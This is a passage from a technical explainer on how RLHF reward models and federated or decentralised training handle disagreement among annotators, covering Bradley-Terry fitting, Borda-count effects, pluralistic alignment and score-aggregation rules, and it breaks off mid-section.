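# Learning from annotators who disagree without centralising their feedback

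## What does it mean to learn from annotators without collecting their answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after its initial training on text, so that its responses come closer to what people want. People called annotators read a prompt and two candidate responses and pick the one they prefer. A developer gathers many of these choices and uses them to train a reward model, a function that gives higher scores to the kind of response annotators picked. The language model then learns to produce responses that score well.

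Usually the developer holds all the raw feedback (the prompts, the responses and each annotator's individual choices) in one place and fits one reward model to it. Other methods leave the raw feedback with the people or institutions that produced it. Each person or institution trains on its own comparisons and shares only the result, such as model parameters or a few scores. Most of the theory behind these methods concerns tasks with a right answer, such as labelling images. Preferences are harder because two annotators can sincerely give opposite answers to the same question.

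### From comparisons to a reward model

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give an example of a prompt that divides people: a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Suppose response A offers comfort through the user's faith, and response B is a secular reminder that healing takes time. A reward model gives them the scores r(A) and r(B). To connect scores with choices, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring A to B is the logistic function σ of the reward difference:

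$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that the annotator picks A, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) set out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, this amounts to minimising a log-loss summed over all comparisons. If an annotator preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, that comparison contributes

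$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

With the gap at 1, an annotator who picks A adds 0.31 to the loss and one who picks B adds 1.31. Each vote pushes on the gap with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so a vote for A pushes it up with a force of 0.27 and a vote for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. If 73 votes in 100 go to A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 ≈ 27 × 0.73) and the gap settles at 1. The calculation does not depend on who cast the votes, which is how pooling distorts disagreement.

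The next step trains the policy, meaning the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses. The developer looks for the policy π that earns a high average reward without straying far from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and β is the weight on the penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A modest lead among annotators can therefore become near-certainty in the finished model, and Halpern and colleagues warn that small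 errors at the reward stage can grow in the same way.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by replacing the reward in the log-loss with β log(π/π_ref). *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, 2026) starts from DPO to train across many sites, partly because DPO removes a stage of the older pipeline.

### What pluralistic alignment asks for

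Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people with differing values, and it treats disagreement among annotators as part of what the system should learn. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so the grieving user would see both kinds of comfort. Under steerable pluralism, a model answers faithfully from a perspective it has been given, such as that of a religious believer. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a given population does, so if 73% of people choose A, the model answers A 73% of the time.

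Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of pluralism cannot be tested until someone specifies the population whose preferences count. They imagine two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers would match the overall 50:50 split exactly but get both groups wrong. They also distinguish pluralism from personalisation, which means learning a reward model or policy that varies by annotator or group. A model can predict one user's preferences very well without representing the disagreement in that user's country.

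Much of the disagreement between annotators may be about style or unclear prompts rather than values. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets of comparisons. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers classified samples of these cases by hand, allowing several causes for each. The most common cause was how long an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also frequent causes. Disputes over whether a request was safe to answer played a part in 16% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample.

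These were mostly requests from real use, and the responses were not designed to bring out differences of values. To bring out such differences, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For everyday prompts, they offered responses curated to lie at opposite poles of known value dimensions, along with a balanced response and a default one. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models of the time, measured on the same dimensions, matched only 41% of the human preference scores. Comparing two responses with the same outlook cannot reveal differences of outlook among annotators, however many of them judge the pair. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) sought to bring out differences of values by having 1,500 participants rate responses on contested, value-laden subjects, and it linked every rating to a profile of the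 person who gave it.

Annotators can appear to disagree without holding conflicting values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up a preference on the spot. In that paper, removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Other annotators interpret the question differently. For example, one takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A real difference of values may justify a separate reward model for each annotator, whereas a difference over the word "helpful" calls for a better question. The taxonomy in *Beyond Consensus* (2026) covers both kinds of difference, tracing disagreement to the data and the task as well as to the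 annotator.

### Whose judgement prevails, and where the data lie

Learning from annotators who disagree, without pooling their answers, involves two problems that are easy to confuse, though solving one can leave the other unsolved. The first is whose judgement prevails when annotators want incompatible things. The second is where the raw feedback is kept during training.

A laboratory could collect every comparison centrally and still train many models for many outlooks. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each laboratory write many constitutions (documents that set out a model's intended values) and build a different AI on each. This plan requires neither centralising the data nor keeping it local. Conversely, a thousand hospitals could keep all their feedback on site and jointly train one model that follows the majority, which would improve privacy but not help the minority. The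 research field also tends to separate work on disagreement from work on privacy. The call for papers for the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop's *Pluralistic AI* meeting in July 2026 lists methods for annotation disagreement under machine learning, and privacy under human-computer interaction.

### What can leave a client

A client is a participant in training that keeps its own data. It may be one annotator, a device, an institution or a group. Instead of raw feedback, a client can send any of the following.

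| What leaves the client | What it consists of | What the receiver can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The numbers that make up the client's trained model, or the change in them since the last round | Average them with those of other clients |
| Gradients | The direction and size of the correction that the client's comparisons call for | Take one joint training step |
| Scores for proposed responses | The client's rating of each response that the receiver puts forward | Choose among responses without holding the client's model |
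| One number | For example, the client's average loss under a candidate model | Tell which candidate suits the client better |
| Similarity statistics | For example, how often two clients agree on a shared set of prompts | Decide which clients should learn from each other |

The messages vary enormously in size. In *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential*, Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026) estimate that sending all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 280 gigabytes per client per round. The standard remedy is to freeze the model and train only a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter (LoRA). For a 7-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the adapter has 168 million parameters and takes up about 670 megabytes, roughly a fortieth of the full model's size. (They also mention a 2,000-fold saving, which does not fit those figures.)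 Hospitals with good networks could send that much every round, but a phone would struggle to. A list of scores takes up a few bytes per response. All these messages are computed from the raw feedback and can leak some of it.

### Three architectures

In **pooled** training, annotators send their raw feedback to the developer, who minimises the loss over all of it. The developer can inspect an odd comparison, drop an unreliable annotator or start again with a different method.

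**Federated learning** keeps a central server but not a central dataset. The server sends the current model to the clients, or to a sample of them. Each client takes several training steps on its own comparisons and returns its new parameters θᵢ. The server averages these and sends out the result for another round:

$$\theta \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

where nᵢ is the number of comparisons client i holds. This choice of weights already settles part of the question of whose judgement prevails. If one hospital holds 600 comparisons, a second 300 and a small clinic 100, the clinic's parameters count for a tenth of the average, whatever the number of patients or the strength of feeling behind them. And when two clients rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders, their corrections can point in opposite directions, so that, as Jiang and colleagues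 put it, the averaged model satisfies no client well.

**Decentralised learning** has no server. Participants form a network and exchange parameters only with their neighbours. In each round participant i averages the parameters it holds and receives, then corrects the result using its own comparisons:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j M_{ij}\,\theta_j - \eta\,\nabla L_i(\theta_i)$$

Lᵢ is participant i's own loss, ∇Lᵢ its gradient and η the step size. The mixing matrix M holds the weights each participant uses to average its neighbours' parameters; Mᵢⱼ is zero when i and j are not linked. Jiang and colleagues tested a ring of five clients, each giving weight 0.5 to its own parameters and 0.25 to each neighbour's. What one client learns reaches its neighbours in one round and the whole ring in two. Larger and sparser networks take longer. Each participant's overhead grows with the number of its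 neighbours, as Jiang notes, and training ends with one model per participant. If the averaging succeeds, these models are nearly identical, a state known as consensus. Consensus may be the wrong goal when annotators have conflicting values.

### The case for decentralising

The most common argument is that sending some feedback elsewhere would be illegal or improper. Jiang gives the examples of a doctor rating two treatment recommendations, a phone user choosing between two assistant responses and a driver comparing two suggested routes. The doctor's rating may be linked to a patient's record. Jiang and colleagues cite HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and the European Union's GDPR, which restricts using data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. They concede that compliance depends on details such as consent and de-identification, so their description of federated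 training with added privacy protections as "architecturally compliant" is too strong.

A second argument is that institutions unwilling to hand over valuable judgements could still contribute to a shared model while keeping control of their data. The same paper's examples include a rural hospital in Kenya and a legal clinic in Bangladesh. Jiang and colleagues also claim that central collection drifts towards English-speaking, Western and well-off annotators for structural reasons that are hard to fix. This claim looks too strong. Zhang, Milli and colleagues centrally collected 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Five countries cannot represent the whole world, but the result suggests that money and effort can correct much of the bias.

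The third argument is about power, specifically whose judgement prevails. *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a statement published by the AI company Thinking Machines in July 2026, objects that the values of AI "are decided in a handful of places", and that any single such place invites capture. The company wants organisations and individuals to put their own values into model weights that they own. A firm could fully satisfy this argument even if it uploaded all its raw feedback to a training service, as long as it owned the resulting model. Thinking Machines builds tools for such customisation, so it stands to gain if the argument succeeds.

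However, decentralisation can weaken accountability. Regulators can hold the operator of a federated server responsible, but in a network of anonymous peers they may have nobody to hold responsible. Jiang and colleagues accept that the EU AI Act requires an identifiable deployer, so in practice they aim for a nearly decentralised system of credentialed institutions with a few auditing nodes. They have no full answer to sabotage, because an attacker who injects medical misinformation can look the same, from the updates alone, as a community that sincerely distrusts doctors.

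Decentralising may also reduce accuracy. In the same paper's small trial, with five simulated clients and 120 comparisons, pooled DPO reduced the loss to about 0.42. The better of two federated versions reached 0.62. The other federated version and a decentralised one stalled between 0.68 and 0.70, close to the 0.69 loss from giving each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred.

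## What happens to disagreement when one reward model is fitted to everyone?

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A Bradley-Terry model fits this split exactly, with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and anyone who knows the gap can recover the 60:40 split. But if the developer then trains a policy only to maximise this reward, it gives A every time, and the other 40% never see the response they prefer.

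The penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits how far the trained policy favours the majority's choice. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and the reference model gives each equally often, the trained policy gives A 60% of the time when the penalty's weight β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1. In their survey, Halpern and colleagues call this preference collapse, in which strong optimisation concentrates the policy on a few high-scoring responses, amplifying majority views and narrowing the range of answers. They add that many prominent projects discard the split even earlier, by replacing the votes on each pair with the majority choice. A 60:40 pair and a unanimous one then look the same in the training data.

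### Why the fit can overrule a majority

With three or more responses, the fitted reward can put the majority's choice second. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. If every annotator judges every pair, B wins seven comparisons, A wins six and C wins two, so B gets the highest reward.

| Response | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total |
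|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

Annotators prefer A to B and A to C by 3 to 2, but the fitted reward model ranks B first. With C's score set at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the model predicts that 42% of annotators prefer A to B, when 60% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an equivalent example in which five people rank colours.

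The reason lies in the pushes that each vote exerts on the scores. They cancel only when each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If P(a ≻ c) is the share of annotators who prefer a to c, the best fit satisfies, for every response a,

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c)$$

Raising a response's score raises its predicted wins, so a response with more total wins must get a higher score. Ranking candidates by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count. B narrowly loses to A, but B's unanimous victory over C gives it two more wins against C than A gets, so B has more wins in total.

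Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks responses exactly by their Borda counts when annotators' choices depend on hidden context. They define hidden context as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function free to give each response any score.

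If the pairs are not drawn uniformly, the order can change. In the example, if the developer draws A and B equally often, A comes first once C makes up less than a fifth of the candidates. The number of paraphrases of C that a language model produces could therefore determine whether A or B ranks higher. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that DPO depends on sampling in the same way, even with unlimited data. They also estimated rewards for different groups of respondents from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions, and the top option on 136 of them. On the remaining questions, about four in five, no change in sampling affected the order.

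A real reward model also cannot score each response separately, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies rewards that are linear in fixed features of a response and notes that such rewards cannot reproduce the Borda count in general. They can even rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the parameters that best fit most of the comparisons may misorder a pair on which all annotators agree.

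Training on majority verdicts removes the Borda effect in the example. A then wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. But when each pair has only one label, the recorded majority is that one person's choice.

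Sometimes no ranking can match every majority preference. If three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, which is called a Condorcet cycle. The fitted reward model gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on pairs that divide 2 to 1. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that whenever no response beats all the others, there must be a cycle. The *Tradeoff* paper cites a proof that the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the pool of annotators grows. That result must depend on how varied their preferences are, since a large population that agrees on everything has no cycles.

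### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A comparison records which response an annotator prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal award for low-income students. RLHF would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less. This would be slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students could miss information about how to afford college.

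No other way of fitting the same data can solve this problem in general. Suppose two types of annotator are equally common, and response A is worth 0 to both. In one population, B is worth 3 to the first type and −1 to the second, so B is better on average. In another, B is worth 1 to the first type and −3 to the second, so A is better on average. If annotators always choose the response worth more to them, both populations split 50:50 between A and B. An algorithm given only anonymous choices must return the same answer for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them. Shirali and colleagues extended this impossibility result to any continuous model of choice, including Bradley-Terry.

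Shirali and colleagues also argue that the average reward is the natural target when one policy must serve everyone. For each type of annotator, comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards, not their overall level. That level can determine who counts as worst off, so a rule that maximises the lowest reward has no stable answer without another way to compare people. They proved that only weighted sums avoid this problem. Giving people unequal weights would need a justification.

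DPO can fail to rank the response with the highest average reward first. In one example, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium first. Medium wins only about 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the example shows the direction of the error better than its size. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of loss function, as well as safety training, may contribute to the blandness of models that feel like "the safe average".

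Information about annotators makes better methods possible. If a dataset records that the same person made two choices, developers can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people and partly correct DPO for it. Shirali and colleagues then consider a much richer dataset, in which someone of every type judges every pair. If each type follows the Bradley-Terry model and Δᵤ is type u's reward gap between A and B, then

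$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all types choose } A)}{\Pr(\text{all types choose } B)} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

The unanimous verdicts therefore give the sum of the gaps, and a version of DPO trained only on those pairs learns the policy with the highest average reward. But it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. With ten types, each undecided between two responses, only one pair in 512 would produce a unanimous verdict. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must discard the disagreements. Developers can use the disagreements by fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging the scores, but they must then train and store all those models.

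Training on unanimous verdicts brought modest gains in the language-model experiment, which fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three simulated annotator types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous choices matched the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous verdicts. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To obtain the unanimous verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew simulated votes until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

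### Reproducing the split

Another response to disagreement is to fit several reward models whose votes divide as the annotators' votes do. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call this pairwise calibration. An ensemble contains k reward functions r₁ to r_k, with weights α₁ to α_k that add up to 1. The share of the ensemble that prefers A to B is

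$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(A) > r_j(B)\big]$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this share and the true share of annotators is at most ε, averaged over prompts and pairs of responses. In the five-annotator example, a reward function that ranks A, B, C with weight 0.6 and another that ranks B, C, A with weight 0.4 reproduce every split perfectly. The best single ranking has an average squared error of about 0.11.

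A small ensemble is enough in principle. Halpern and colleagues proved that for any ε there is an ε-calibrated ensemble whose size grows only in proportion to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. The intuition comes from opinion polling. If the developer could pick k annotators at random and copy their reward functions, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 annotators, that limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about ten percentage points. But the theorem shows only that such an ensemble exists. Finding a perfectly calibrated one is NP-hard even for a single prompt, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

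The researchers build the ensemble one model at a time, training each new reward model on the errors the ensemble still makes and then readjusting all the weights. They tested this on four datasets, with up to eight models based on Llama-3-8B. Three contained human judgements, and the fourth, PersonalLLM, used scores from other models. The average majority on a pair ranged from 63% in MultiPref to 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower calibration error on new prompts than any single model that always sides with one response could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models.

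That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because a single model that always picks a winner has an error of 0.14 on a pair that splits 63:37, however well it is trained. A Bradley-Terry model can predict 63% for the same pair and have no error. The comparison is therefore fairer to a policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer than to the reward model behind it.

Calibration also does not recover the annotators' outlooks. If 40% dissent on one prompt and 40% on another, the totals cannot be used to tell whether the same people dissented both times, so a calibrated ensemble may combine opinions that nobody holds together. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit because their method uses no annotator identities. They also show how to remove reward functions that disagree with the population unusually often, with a bounded loss of calibration. Their test measures only distance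 from the population, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous view from an unusual but coherent one.

### The case for a single model

The Borda winner is often a reasonable compromise. In the five-annotator example, two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so a developer who wants an answer most people can live with might well choose B. Giving more weight to strong feelings also has risks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

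Much disagreement may also be noise. The same researchers proved that if annotators' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, a single reward model ranks responses by their true average value. Careless mistakes might come close to meeting that condition, as might some of the disputes about length and formatting that *Diverging Preferences* found. Opinions of a response that offers comfort through religious faith do not meet it, because they vary far more than opinions of a neutral reply.

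Shared norms are a stronger reason for a single model. A developer may want every user to get the same facts and the same refusals, and Shirali and colleagues accept that agreed standards of truth or safety can matter more than individual preferences. A single policy is also the only option when the system cannot identify which type of user it is serving. Halpern and colleagues concede that on highly contested subjects a neutral answer may be better than one that mirrors the population. A single model also takes less training, because each model added to their ensemble needs another fine-tuning run and may need its own policy.

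However, pooling everything into one score can weaken a shared norm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons labelled for helpfulness, for harmlessness or for a mixture of the two, using GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7% of these prompts, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The mixed model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1%. A version that predicted a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the bottom of that range, cut the figure to 13.4% and lost only two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness. One model can therefore represent a conflict between standards if it predicts more than one number per response.

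### Why keeping the data local does not protect a minority

None of these effects depends on where the comparisons are stored. The pooled loss is a sum over comparisons, and grouping them by client does not change the sum. If client i holds nᵢ of the N comparisons in its local dataset Dᵢ, and Lᵢ is its average loss, then

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\, L_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_{c \in D_i} \ell_c(\theta)$$

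The left-hand side is the federated averaging objective with weights proportional to data, and the right-hand side is the pooled loss. The same parameters minimise both.

Suppose the two hospitals have 900 comparisons between them, with 70% at each favouring A, and the clinic has 100, all favouring B. Pooling gives 630 votes for A and 370 for B, so the fitted reward gap is 0.53 in A's favour. At that gap, the hospitals' comparisons contribute a total gradient of 63 towards A and the clinic's contribute 63 towards B, so they cancel. A server that sums these gradients without seeing any comparisons reaches the same gap. A policy that maximises the resulting reward always gives A, even to the clinic's patients.

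The result can differ when clients take many training steps between rounds. Each hospital would reach a gap of 0.85 if it fitted its own data fully. The clinic's votes are unanimous, so its gap would keep falling for as long as training continued. If training stopped when the clinic's gap was −5, the weighted average would be 0.26. This helps the clinic a little, but only because of when training happened to stop, and the policy would still give A every time.

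Keeping comparisons with the people who made them preserves the links between each person's choices, which anonymous pooling discards. Shirali and colleagues showed that using even two linked choices per person can improve on DPO, and Halpern and colleagues report in their survey that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the full mix of annotator types. Each client already holds these links, but plain federated averaging doesn't use them.

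## How can a server combine judgements without seeing the underlying answers?

A server has two main ways to learn from feedback that stays with the clients. It can average the parameters of models that the clients have trained on their own comparisons, or it can generate responses, send them to the clients for scoring and combine the scores. Either way, the developer has to choose a rule for combining the parameters or scores, and that rule determines how much a dissenting client influences the result.

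### Averaging the clients' models

*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) used groups of respondents to the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys as clients. Each client's data are the shares of its group that chose each answer to multiple-choice questions about social, political and economic issues. Together the clients train a preference predictor, a small neural network that takes in a few questions with one group's answers and predicts how that group would answer another question. In each round, every client trains on its own data for six passes and then sends its parameters to the server for federated averaging.

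This differs from averaging ordinary reward models because two groups with opposite opinions supply different example answers, so the same parameters can give opposite predictions for them. The parameters only have to capture how a client's answers to some questions predict its answers to others, a relationship that plain federated averaging ignores. Averaging could still blur the result if that relationship differs between groups, for example if religious belief goes with one view of immigration in one country and the opposite view in another.

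Srewa and colleagues trained the predictor on 60% of the groups and tested it on the other 40%. Its predictions for these new groups were about 4% better than those of a centrally trained predictor, and their quality varied about as much from group to group. They also report that the federated predictor converged 46% faster, after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes over the data. But each round contained six passes, so the federated version needed about 3,800 passes, more than three times as many. The 4% gain also doesn't show that keeping data local improves accuracy, because a developer who held all the data could divide it among simulated clients, run the same procedure and get the same predictor.

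Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) went further in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, using the averaged model to train a language model. In their simpler method, FedBis, each client trains a selector, which reads a prompt with two responses and outputs A or B. The server averages the clients' selectors over many rounds. It then generates pairs of responses to its own prompts, labels them with the finished selector and trains the language model on the labels with DPO.

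In a summarisation test, the clients were 53 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Before this training, an AI judge rated summaries by the model Gemma-2B above human-written ones 67% of the time. With the best selector, the figure rose to 87%, and LLaMA-2-7B's rose from 77% to 92%. When the clients instead trained the language model directly with DPO and the server averaged the results, Gemma fell to 49% and LLaMA stayed at 77%. Wu and colleagues suggest that direct training did worse because the clients had compared text unlike the model's own writing, whereas the selector labelled the model's own responses.

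For clients who disagree, the same researchers designed FedBiscuit, which trains three or five selectors. At intervals, each client reports its average loss under each selector. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss, then moves clients between selectors until each has about the same number. After training, the selectors vote on each pair of responses, and the majority's choice becomes the label.

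Voting by cluster can misrepresent how clients disagree. With 53 clients and three selectors, the clusters have 18, 18 and 17 members. Suppose that ten members of each larger cluster favour response A, everyone else favours B, and each selector follows its cluster's majority. A then wins by two selectors to one, although 33 of the 53 clients prefer B. A small minority may also have no selector that reflects its view. If only eight clients dissent from a common view, they are outvoted even when all eight are in the smallest cluster, because its other nine members hold that view.

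FedBiscuit did worse than FedBis with two of the three selector models on the summarisation task. Wu and colleagues explain that the people who compared the summaries had met periodically to agree on standards, so they had little left to disagree about. On a question-answering task, FedBiscuit raised LLaMA's win rate against GPT-4 to 5.6%, compared with 5.3% for FedBis and 4.8% for the original model, but the reported margins of error are 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Each of the 200 artificial clients in that test held Reddit questions from a different mix of subjects, and the "preferred" answer was the one with more likes, so the clients differed more in subject than in values. Neither test measured whether clients in a minority received responses they liked.

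### Sending out responses and collecting scores

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the language model on the server and ask the groups only for scores. Each group is a country in the Pew surveys. Training repeats the following steps:

1. The language model answers a batch of survey questions, and the server sends its answers to every group.
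2. Each group runs the PluralLLM predictor on a few of its own survey results to estimate how its members would answer the same questions.
3. Each group scores the language model's answers by how close they come to that estimate, and returns the scores.
4. The server combines the scores into one reward per answer.
5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards.

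Once the clients have trained the predictor, no parameters need to travel, though the scores can still reveal something about a group's survey results.

The language model answers each question by predicting how people would respond. One question asks whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little or about the right amount, with a fourth option for people who don't know. The model has to predict what share of "a typical group" would choose each option or, in another version of the task, rank the options. Because the prompt doesn't name a country, the same answer has to fit Nigeria, Germany and every other country as well as possible. The model therefore learns a compromise between countries rather than how to answer from any one country's point of view.

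### Turning many scores into one

Suppose three groups score a response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.60, which hides how badly the response suits the third group. The minimum is 0.10, which ignores the other two groups. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules that covers both of these and everything in between:

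$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

Here rᵢ is the score from group i, N is the number of groups and α is a number the developer chooses in advance. When α is 0, the rule is defined as the plain average. As α falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum, and as α rises towards infinity, it approaches the maximum. The table compares the response above with another that all three groups score 0.5.

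| Rule | Scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | Scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.50 | First response |
| α = 5 | 0.78 | 0.50 | First response |
| Average (α = 0) | 0.60 | 0.50 | First response |
| α = −1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | First response |
| α = −5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | Second response |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | Second response |

The two responses switch order when α is about −1.5. Each group's influence on training is proportional to exp(αrᵢ), so at α = −5 the third group has 95% of the influence over the first response, the second group 3% and the first group 2%.

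Park and colleagues chose this family because it meets conditions from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. Under one of these, the Pigou-Dalton principle, moving some reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, should not make the outcome worse. Moving 0.1 from the first group to the third changes the scores to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The combined reward rises from 0.31 to 0.40 at α = −5, but falls from 0.78 to 0.72 at α = 5. A developer who wants to satisfy the principle must therefore choose an α of zero or below.

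All these rules need scores that are comparable between groups. The plain average needs only a common unit, because adding the same amount to all of one group's scores does not change which response wins. The other rules also need a common zero point, which comparisons alone do not provide. Shirali and colleagues found this for the minimum. In the survey experiments, every score measures how far one set of percentages or rankings is from another, so the groups share a scale, though the same distance may matter more to one group than to another.

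A group can also exaggerate its scores, and a server that never receives the raw feedback cannot check them. Suppose three groups' true scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for one response and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 for another. The minimum rule favours the first response, by 0.6 to 0.5, but if the third group falsely scores that response at 0.1, the second wins. The average rule is harder to manipulate. Under it, the same lie lowers the first response's reward from 0.77 to 0.60, and the first response still beats the second, which has 0.57. Park and colleagues use auction theory to design a remedy in which annotators bear a cost that depends on what they report, set so that honesty is their best strategy. They developed it for annotators who state how strongly they favour each answer, and nobody has yet built it into these federated systems.

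### Giving more weight to groups with low past scores

A fixed α takes no account of how well a group has fared in earlier rounds. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, use a rule that does, which they had introduced in their earlier paper with slightly different settings. The server keeps a running score h for each group g and updates it with the group's average score r̄ in the latest batch:

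$$h_g \leftarrow 0.8\,h_g + 0.2\,\bar r_g$$

About half of any lasting change in a group's scores feeds through in three rounds. The running scores from earlier rounds set the weights:

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

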